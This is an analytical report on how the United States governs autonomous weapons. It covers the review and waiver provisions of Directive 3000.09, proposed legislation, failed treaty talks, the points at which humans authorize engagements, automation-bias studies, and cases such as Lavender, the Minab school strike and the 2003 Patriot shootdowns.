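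For the imagined munition, that judgment might be an officer's decision to search a particular box at a particular hour, after checking that no friendly or civilian vehicles are likely to be there. Whether that is enough depends on conditions in the search area, which the directive cannot specify. An officer might know nearly everything that matters before a launch over empty desert, but the same 40-minute search over a road full of refugees would leave the important judgments to the software.

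Flexibility is useful here because a strict rule that a person must approve every target would either disable automatic ship defenses or need so many exceptions that it would stop being strict. But it also means that nobody can use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to prove that a weapon fails. Two panels could read the same test report, disagree about what is appropriate, and both be following the directive.

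### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The first version of the directive, dated November 21, 2012, had the same two-stage structure and central phrase. Its three reviewers were the policy chief, a single under secretary who then handled both technology and purchasing, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who has since been replaced as a reviewer by the Vice Chairman. The 2023 revision added the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, extended the older defensive exemption to networked systems, and created the working group. It also limits exempt defensive weapons to materiel targets, whereas the 2012 text barred them from selecting humans as targets.

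The 2023 version of the directive drops a 2012 safeguard for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as a missile carried by a drone. Under the 2012 rule, if the platform's communications failed or degraded, the weapon could not select and engage targets that an authorized person had not already chosen.

The deletion may have less practical effect than it appears to, even though jamming is the main reason to let a drone choose its own targets, as Russia's V2U reportedly does. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to start choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it loses the semi-autonomous exemption and needs senior review. The older rule was also a condition for skipping review and did not ban such weapons outright. But it gave designers a specific instruction, and it covered drones that started choosing targets by accident. Engineers now have to derive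 the same protection from the definitions and the general requirement to guard against failures, which the directive lists as including degraded communications.

### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any one of the four officials who take part in the reviews. A weapon that would otherwise need three approvals at each of two reviews can then reach the field with the agreement of only two officials.

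The directive does not define urgent need, put an end date on a waiver or require the officials to carry out the review later. But the waiver covers only the approvals and the checks attached to them. The separate sections that require realistic testing and a legal review remain in force, as do the law of war and the rules of engagement. The 2012 version stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review, but the 2023 version only implies this by limiting which sections the waiver covers.

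Some such exception is hard to avoid. If an enemy began sinking ships with a new kind of drone, few governments would hold back an effective countermeasure until three officials finished their review. But in a long war almost any useful weapon is urgently needed, so the exception could cover almost all of them. Giving each exception an expiry date would address this with little drawback, because forces could use the weapon at once while the review was completed.

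As of early December 2026, the Pentagon had not disclosed how many weapons it had reviewed, approved or rejected, or how often it had used the waiver. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but those go to its defense committees. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review stops bad weapons, improves them, or approves every weapon submitted, as Rumsfeld approved every strike referred to him in 2003.

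### Too weak or too slow

Human Rights Watch published its first report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons two days before the Pentagon issued the 2012 directive. It still supports a ban, and wants a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" over the use of force and prohibits autonomous weapons that target people. From that standpoint, better drafting would not fix the directive's defects, because it binds only the United States, U.S. officials can waive it, and a later administration can rewrite it without asking Congress.

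Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, has stressed that the directive prohibits no particular type of weapon but sets requirements a weapon must meet before the military can have it. On this view, the review helps developers as well as restrains them, because a program manager who wrongly believes that autonomous weapons are forbidden will never propose a good one. This argument does not answer Human Rights Watch's complaint that the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

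The current administration complains of delay. In NSPM-11, a White House memorandum signed on June 5, 2026, President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's adoption of AI. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who said in October that the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving ...".

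Counter-drone weapons are a weak example for critics of the senior review, however, because a supervised system that shoots down drones attacking a base with people on it is already exempt. The argument is stronger for offensive weapons such as the imagined munition, whose software may need to change faster than two rounds of approval allow. To avoid this delay, officials could approve a range of changes in advance, such as any retraining that keeps the same targets and passes a fixed set of tests. The directive arguably permits this already, because a modified weapon needs a new review only if it falls outside the scope of the old one, and the reviewing officials set that scope.

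NSPM-11 allowed 90 days for updating Directive 3000.09. That period ended on September 3, 2026, but no revised text had been made public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so part of the new policy could stay secret even if the update is published.

The memorandum leaves room for very different revisions. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but also directs the national security agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It requires AI systems to be controllable, but defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon could meet that definition without anyone approving its targets beforehand. The Pentagon could keep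 all six approvals and comply with the memorandum, but it could also drop most of them and still claim to comply.

Just Security argues that the directive's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. For senior review, the most useful update would be a clearer line between semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that search for targets on their own. As seekers improve and drones stay in the air longer, more weapons escape review because that line is unclear.

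### What the Senate committee would put into law

Directive 3000.09 is an internal order that the Pentagon can change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of it into law through the annual defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's text would codify the existing review and specify what human judgment requires of a weapon's design. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end an engagement. The weapon would have to include fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control, give operators enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

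The last requirement would be especially useful after a mistake. If a drone hits a bus, investigators could look at what its software detected and why it classified the bus as a target, instead of guessing from the wreckage. Stopping an engagement is harder to guarantee, because jamming can keep the order to stop from reaching the drone. The value of the rule therefore depends on what the weapon does by default when it loses contact, which the deleted 2012 rule addressed.

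The committee also wants a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This would begin to provide the evidence needed to decide how many keyholders a weapon should have. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they reveal patterns sooner. But the repository would depend on units reporting them, and a unit that expects punishment for a near miss has an incentive to record the flight as normal.

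The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work against enemies who adapt. The Arms Control Association notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A legal duty to run realistic trials does little good if the office can afford only a few hundred flights when it needs thousands.

None of this amounts to opposition to autonomous weapons, since the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its text would prohibit applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The design requirements make that phrase more specific than the directive does, but they cover what people must be able to do, which does not ensure that a person who can intervene will look at the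 screen.

### One key in place of three

The committee largely followed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill keeps most of the directive's checks but changes who must approve a weapon. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering alone would verify a weapon before development, and again before fielding after consulting the Vice Chairman, who would have no veto. The bill would give the review the force of law but reduce the required approvals from three to one.

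The bill is stricter in other ways. Developers would face review earlier, before prototyping or formal development, depending on the program's route. A verification would last three years, whereas approvals under the directive do not expire. Weapons exempt under the directive would also need verification, unless the bill exempted them. The bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, and it mentions analysts alongside commanders and operators, so it could reach the targeting software that the directive doesn't cover.

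The bill's two "levels of human judgment" sort weapons by risk. Level 1 weapons pose little or no danger to people if they fail, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high danger. The review provisions do not assign a different human role to each level. A natural next step would be to require, for example, approval of each target for Level 2 weapons outside a defined area.

The bill would exempt supervised defenses against sudden or massed attacks wherever they operate, while the directive exempts them only for local defense of people. Exempt weapons would also be free of the bill's general requirements on human judgment and testing, although the Pentagon's own rules could still apply. For a weapon deployed in a conflict, the under secretary could temporarily waive an updated legal review, even for more than a year, which the directive's waiver does not allow.

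One exemption would let the Secretary of Defense field a weapon that no human continuously monitors if a review found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees, any one of which could veto the decision within 30 days. This resembles dual-key control between two branches of government, with silence counting as consent. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a veto by one house of Congress over an executive decision, and the same reasoning would threaten a veto by a single committee.

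### Rival bills and an unfinished vote

Other lawmakers want controls closer to the attack. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would require accountable individuals for each covered system, including semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritize or recommend targets. The directive exempts these weapons from senior review. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and the committee took substantial parts of its text from Kelly's work with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

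In July two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced a bill under which any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported. Because of the word "or", a commander could satisfy the rule with oversight and never approve a target. A more demanding clause would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This kind of separate evidence makes a second keyholder worth having, though an outdated map would satisfy the clause as well as a recent photograph. Missile defense would be exempt.

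The committee's framework was not yet law in mid-November 2026. The committee approved the defense bill 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). On July 14, a motion to begin debate in the full Senate got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Democrats blocked it over the war in Iran, not autonomous weapons. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House version separately orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons.

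On November 17, former congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the new Congress will have to start again. Even if it does, negotiators from the two chambers can first rewrite or drop the provisions on autonomous weapons.

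## At which points can a human authorize an engagement?

After senior review has settled that troops may have a weapon, people still have to approve its use, and they can do so at several moments between planning and impact. An *authorization point* is a step at which a named human must approve before the process continues. A force can require approval when it decides which classes of target a weapon may attack, when it draws up a target list, when it releases a mission within limits of area and time, or just before each attack. It can also give someone the power to abort an attack under way. An approver who decides later can know more about what the weapon will hit, but needs a working link and enough time to check the target.

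### Twelve drones and six howitzers

Suppose six tracked enemy howitzers have been shelling a brigade. Radar traces the shells back to a firing position, but the crews usually drive off within minutes. The brigade sends twelve loitering drones to a 4-by-5-kilometer area around that position. They take 10 minutes to arrive and may search for 30 minutes. Their software recognizes howitzers by shape and heat, and a drone that finds one dives on it.

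| What a human approves | What the approver knows | How long the approval lasts | What can change before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class of targets: enemy howitzers | How well the software recognized howitzers in tests | Months or years, until someone withdraws it | Nearly everything, including the terrain and the enemy's decoys |
| A target list: these six guns | Intelligence on the battery and its last known position | Minutes for guns that move, perhaps years for a building | The guns leave, or the file goes out of date |
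| A mission: this area, for 30 minutes | A recent picture of the area and the positions of friendly troops | 40 minutes from launch | Other vehicles and people enter the area |
| One engagement: this gun, now | A live image of the gun and its surroundings | Seconds | The gun moves, or someone walks up to it |
| Nothing, but a human can abort | Whatever the drones transmit | Until a diving drone can no longer turn away | The link fails |

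Approval of a class of targets usually takes the form of a target library. Robert Work, Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, describes these libraries in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Center for a New American Security, 2021). The software compares what its sensors detect with the signatures of approved targets and attacks only if they match. For the CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, requiring a match was nearly enough to prevent mistaken attacks. The mine listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo at a hostile submarine. There were no civilian submarines, and friendly crews knew where the minefields were. A match is less reliable for a drone that hunts howitzers, because the drone could mistake a tractor or excavator for a gun, and it may fly over an ally that uses the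 same guns.

A list is narrower, but software that recognizes a model of howitzer can't tell these six from others of the same model. The brigade has to identify them by location, which is soon out of date. A gun moving at 30 kilometers an hour can be anywhere within 5 kilometers of its firing position after 10 minutes, a circle of about 79 square kilometers. After 40 minutes the circle covers about 1,257 square kilometers, because the area grows with the square of the time. The same problem applied to the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s. If it found no ship at the expected place, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch.

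The brigade's limits on the mission cut that search to 20 square kilometers. Some of the howitzers will escape, but the drones will also meet fewer vehicles that nobody meant to attack. An earlier American weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, could search 62 square miles, about eight times as much, for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search grew larger or longer. A data link would have let someone check each target, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

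An attack that an officer can only abort goes ahead unless somebody acts, so the power to abort is not strictly an authorization point. If jamming cuts the link, a drone that needs approval for each engagement doesn't attack, but one that an officer can only abort still does, unless its designers programmed it to break off. Even with the link intact, the officer may have too little time to abort. A drone that dives from 600 meters at 60 meters a second hits the ground in 10 seconds. If the video arrives one second late, the officer takes five seconds to react, and the command takes another second to reach the drone, it has only three seconds left to turn away.

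### One strike, five answers

Suppose that 22 minutes into the search, a howitzer from a different enemy battery drives into the area and stops beside a farmhouse where a family is sheltering. A drone dives on the howitzer. Did the brigade authorize the attack?

If the brigade approves only classes of target, it authorized this attack because the vehicle is an enemy howitzer, but if it approves lists of specific targets, it did not, because this howitzer was on no list. A mission approval covers the attack, which fell inside the approved area and the 30 minutes, although the officer who gave it knew nothing of the howitzer or the family. If the brigade approves each engagement, it authorized this one only if an officer saw the image, which would probably have shown the farmhouse, and agreed. If an officer could only abort the attack, it counts as authorized because nobody stopped it, even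 if the officer was watching another drone.

The drones' class under Directive 3000.09 also depends on when a human authorizes the engagement. They are semi-autonomous if an officer selects each target gun, operator-supervised if an officer can only abort, and otherwise autonomous with no supervision. An army that says "a human authorizes every strike" could mean any of these, so outsiders learn little from the claim unless the army specifies the point of authorization.

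Armies usually combine several approvals, so the keyholders see partly separate evidence, such as the target list a lawyer checks and the video an officer watches. But each may rely on the other to do the checking. The lawyer may expect someone to look at the target before the shot, while the officer may assume that anything on the list is a lawful target.

### Two proposals for where the decision belongs

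The seven principles in the CNAS paper place the essential decision at mission release. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill, and responsibility for that decision can never pass to a machine. Whoever authorizes the attack must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present. Once the attack is authorized, autonomous weapons "may complete the sequence on their own without further human oversight" within the authorized limits of area and time. If the weapon hits noncombatants by mistake, someone must investigate why.

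The main argument against requiring a human to approve each attack is practical. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small warheads called skeets, each of which picks out an armored vehicle and attacks it within seconds. Approving each attack would take 40 operators. Requiring this everywhere might push commanders back to unguided weapons, which kill more bystanders and which nobody can supervise after firing either. The paper adds that mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those mistakes.

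The argument is convincing for skeets, which attack a group of vehicles that a person selected shortly before. It is much weaker for a 30-minute search, during which the approver's knowledge can become outdated. The principles require limits on time and area but give no guidance on how large those limits should be, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed stricter rules in May 2021. These would be internationally binding and would prohibit autonomous weapons that target human beings or whose effects people can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them, for example by allowing use only where no civilians are present. People would also have to supervise the weapons effectively and be able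 to step in and deactivate them in time.

The howitzer mission might meet many of the ICRC's requirements, since its targets are military objects by nature and it is limited in area and time. But the brigade would have to keep a link to the drones, and the farmhouse would be a strong reason not to send them at all. The ICRC does not ask for a human to approve every shot, so its dispute with the CNAS paper is mainly over whether supervision is optional and whether a treaty or each commander should set the limits.

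### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In 2019 they agreed that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. That wording doesn't specify when a human must authorize an engagement, so a government can accept it and still let a human decide only once, before launch. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

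The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the obvious occasion to start negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Halfway through, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and its 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, whose headline also blames Washington.

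Instead, the parties will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Drafting will continue until 2028, and an expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but Russia and the United States joined neither of those treaties. For at least the next two years, each army will probably choose its own authorization points.

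### How people respond to a machine's advice

Every proposal that relies on human approval assumes that the human might refuse. Psychologists have tested this assumption with simulated decisions about force and found strong *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

In two experiments published in 2024 as *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues had 558 participants control a simulated armed drone. Each participant saw eight aerial images for less than a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant could change it before deciding whether to fire. The researchers had told participants to treat the choice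 as real and had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does.

The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance. Whether the robot was physically in the room or on a screen made no difference, though participants trusted a more humanlike virtual robot slightly more.

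The task was deliberately hard, and a person with a faint memory of an image has some reason to defer to an adviser who might have seen it better. Participants could not look at the image again or ask for another source. The results therefore apply more to approvals in which the officer has little evidence beyond the machine's than to those in which the officer has a clear live picture.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a preregistered experiment on who is most likely to over-trust AI, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion, which the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, before answering again. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most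 prone to over-trust it, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. People were more likely to change their answers when the task was harder or when the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

If officers behave similarly, a short introductory course on a targeting system could make them worse approvers than no course at all. Training would need to show them enough of the system's failures to learn when to doubt it. But the participants were members of the public, and professional training might strengthen or weaken the pattern. Trained crews operating Patriot systems shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

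The experiments' results may be too optimistic because both had people commit to an answer before they saw the machine's. In a headquarters, an officer often sees the software's proposed target first and never forms a separate opinion. A simple safeguard would be to hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded a judgment from the raw evidence, at least for a random sample of targets. The sample would also show how often officers change their minds to match the software.

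### Lavender

The best-known claim that human approval has become a formality concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on a system called Lavender, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army reportedly allowed its wide use after a check of several hundred names found it about 90 percent accurate, and officers then spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorizing an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

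If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Checking for a male voice or name would remove the women among them, but not a policeman whose phone habits resembled a fighter's or a man who shared a fighter's nickname. On this account, officers nominally approved each person, but the decision that mattered was the earlier one to trust the list and set the rating that put someone on it.

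The Israeli military denied this, saying it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives.

The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but they conflict less over the checks than it first appears, because an army can require independent verification while its officers, under pressure to produce targets, spend 20 seconds on it. Records of when analysts opened each file, which sources they consulted and how often they rejected a target would largely settle the question. The army has not published any, so the 20-second figure rests on anonymous testimony.

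### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, which stood next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. UN-mandated investigators concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The missiles did not search for their own target, and people made the mistake before launch, when they approved the building as a target.

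News reports on a preliminary US inquiry, summarized by Just Security, traced the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual checks, based on accounts from former officials and others familiar with the campaign. The compound was probably on a target list that Central Command had compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine. Human reviewers would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to suspect anything.

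An analyst had recorded changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missing from the information planners used because the military's systems did not exchange data properly, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Even without the note, someone looking for civilians in a recent image might have caught the error, since the UN-mandated investigators described the school as "clearly identifiable".

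AI's role is much less certain. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting software, helped identify priority targets and choose weapons for the campaign. The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But neither report shows that software proposed this building. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and a human-built list, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily use Maven's Claude-based tools. Outlook India later reported that the Pentagon's own investigation partly blamed AI-assisted targeting.

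Only the investigation's findings could show how large that share was, and the Pentagon had not released them by early December. In July the inquiry had been with a military command for months, but leaders had still not ordered a standard review of the intelligence, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). By October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

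AI could have contributed without choosing the school. Software that cuts planning from days to minutes can send reviewers more targets than they have time to examine. Albergotti raises this danger while clearing AI of the original error. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). It is not known whether haste weakened the review of this target.

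The UN investigators found that the United States had acted recklessly and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", as quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). They did not treat the existence of human checks as a defense. The legal scholar Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the investigators could have made a more convincing case. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

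Central Command has since changed its procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Staff must review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike, using more public information about civilian activity nearby. Maven now flags inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian. These checks could catch a new wall or a business listing that a tired reviewer overlooks. Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so an outdated entry will remain until a person acts on the warning.

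## What did the 2003 Patriot shootdowns show about human approval?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. In both cases, soldiers took the step that allowed the missile to launch. Unlike the volunteers in experiments on automation bias, these soldiers were trained crews who believed that they or the troops they were defending were under attack.

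The Patriot is a ground-based defense against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control van, where a small crew watches *tracks*, the symbols for objects the radar has detected. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, but an operator must authorize each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

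### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent at about 18,000 feet, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly, got no reply and launched, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

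The software's criteria were very broad because they reflected the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The query used *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a radio signal. A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because equipment fails. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. A reply in the encrypted Mode 4 would have prevented the engagement. The battery had not received the codes for the simpler Mode 1, so it could not try that mode, but a power failure might have silenced both. The software also used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile, so the silence gave the crew no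 separate reason to believe the classification.

The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its battalion, not that the weapon chose its own targets. The inquiry judged that the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

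The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defense, so the crew's own approval was enough. The system was probably in semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents an operator confirmed an engagement in that mode, and this description fits the Tornado shootdown much better than the later F/A-18 shootdown.

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry says about a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says less than 10 seconds. The two figures may refer to different intervals. The crew might have had time to ask the neighboring battery for help in a minute, but not in 10 seconds. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews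 to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The US investigation found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, as the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported.

### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, which destroyed a Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This improvised safeguard failed ten days after the Tornado was lost.

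On April 2, 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier after a mission over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command center, which also labeled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile heading for itself and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made the soldiers "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

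So three groups of soldiers agreed, but they probably did not have separate evidence. Hawley says the system had displayed a false ballistic missile track, later traced to electromagnetic interference. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce such "ghost tracks". The second battery's radar may therefore have helped create the false track that its crew seemed to confirm.

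Accounts of the final approval differ. In Central Command's summary, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the battalion's tactical director said, "Bring your launchers to ready," and meant only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor's own seeker found White's jet.

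If Hawley is right, the tactical director controlled whether the weapon fired and set it off unintentionally, having forgotten or never known the batteries' settings. The nuclear-armed B-1 avoided this problem by requiring one code to unlock its bombs and another to release them. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley considered hindsight. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

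Pilots already distrusted the Patriot because its radars often locked on to them. On March 25, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. In his last email home, White listed avoiding Patriots among his main worries, according to UPI (2003).

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were fratricides. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, pointed out that the nine missiles arrived amid some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights per missile. Iraq launched more than nine missiles. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an Army report that documented 23, which would still mean about 1,800 flights per missile.

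Two wrong engagements in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,500. The table shows why that rate was not good enough, even though it would look excellent in a test report. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the system engages every real missile and that each friendly flight carries the same small risk of a wrong engagement.

| Risk per friendly flight | Expected wrong engagements in 41,000 flights | Share of engagements that are wrong, with 9 real missiles | Share that are wrong, with 900 real missiles |
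|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the 2003 rate) | 2 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4.4% | 0.05% |

Software with a given error rate deserves far more trust during a heavy missile attack than when the sky is full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board made this point about the Patriot, whose largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions crews faced in 2003. The record was even worse for anti-radiation missiles, because the only supposed one that US units engaged was actually the Tornado.

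A second key is also easier to justify here than for ordinary strike requests, because bad requests made up a larger share. Suppose a second keyholder who approves 90 percent of valid requests and 5 percent of bad ones had independently checked all 11 engagements. On average, that person would have stopped 1.9 of the two fratricides and blocked 0.9 of the nine valid shots. The extra key would then do more good than harm if a wrongful shootdown is at least half as harmful as a missed missile, compared with a factor of 17 for ordinary strike requests.

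Judged only by lives saved, though, a second key still might not be worthwhile. The two shootdowns killed three people, so the extra check would have prevented more deaths than it caused only if each missed missile killed about three people or fewer on average. Many missiles land harmlessly, but in 1991 a software timing error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The calculation also assumes that the second check is independent, and neither shootdown had an independent check.

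### Crews, organizations or software?

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. When the head of the Army's air defense branch asked him to study the shootdowns, the general described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment, and that the Army had made the task harder.

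The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less to confuse with a target. The Army originally advised against using that mode. But after the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic mode, while cutting training and putting less experienced soldiers in the crews. Training consisted largely of drills. An Army inquiry into the shootdowns concluded that the system was "too lethal" to give to crews with such limited training.

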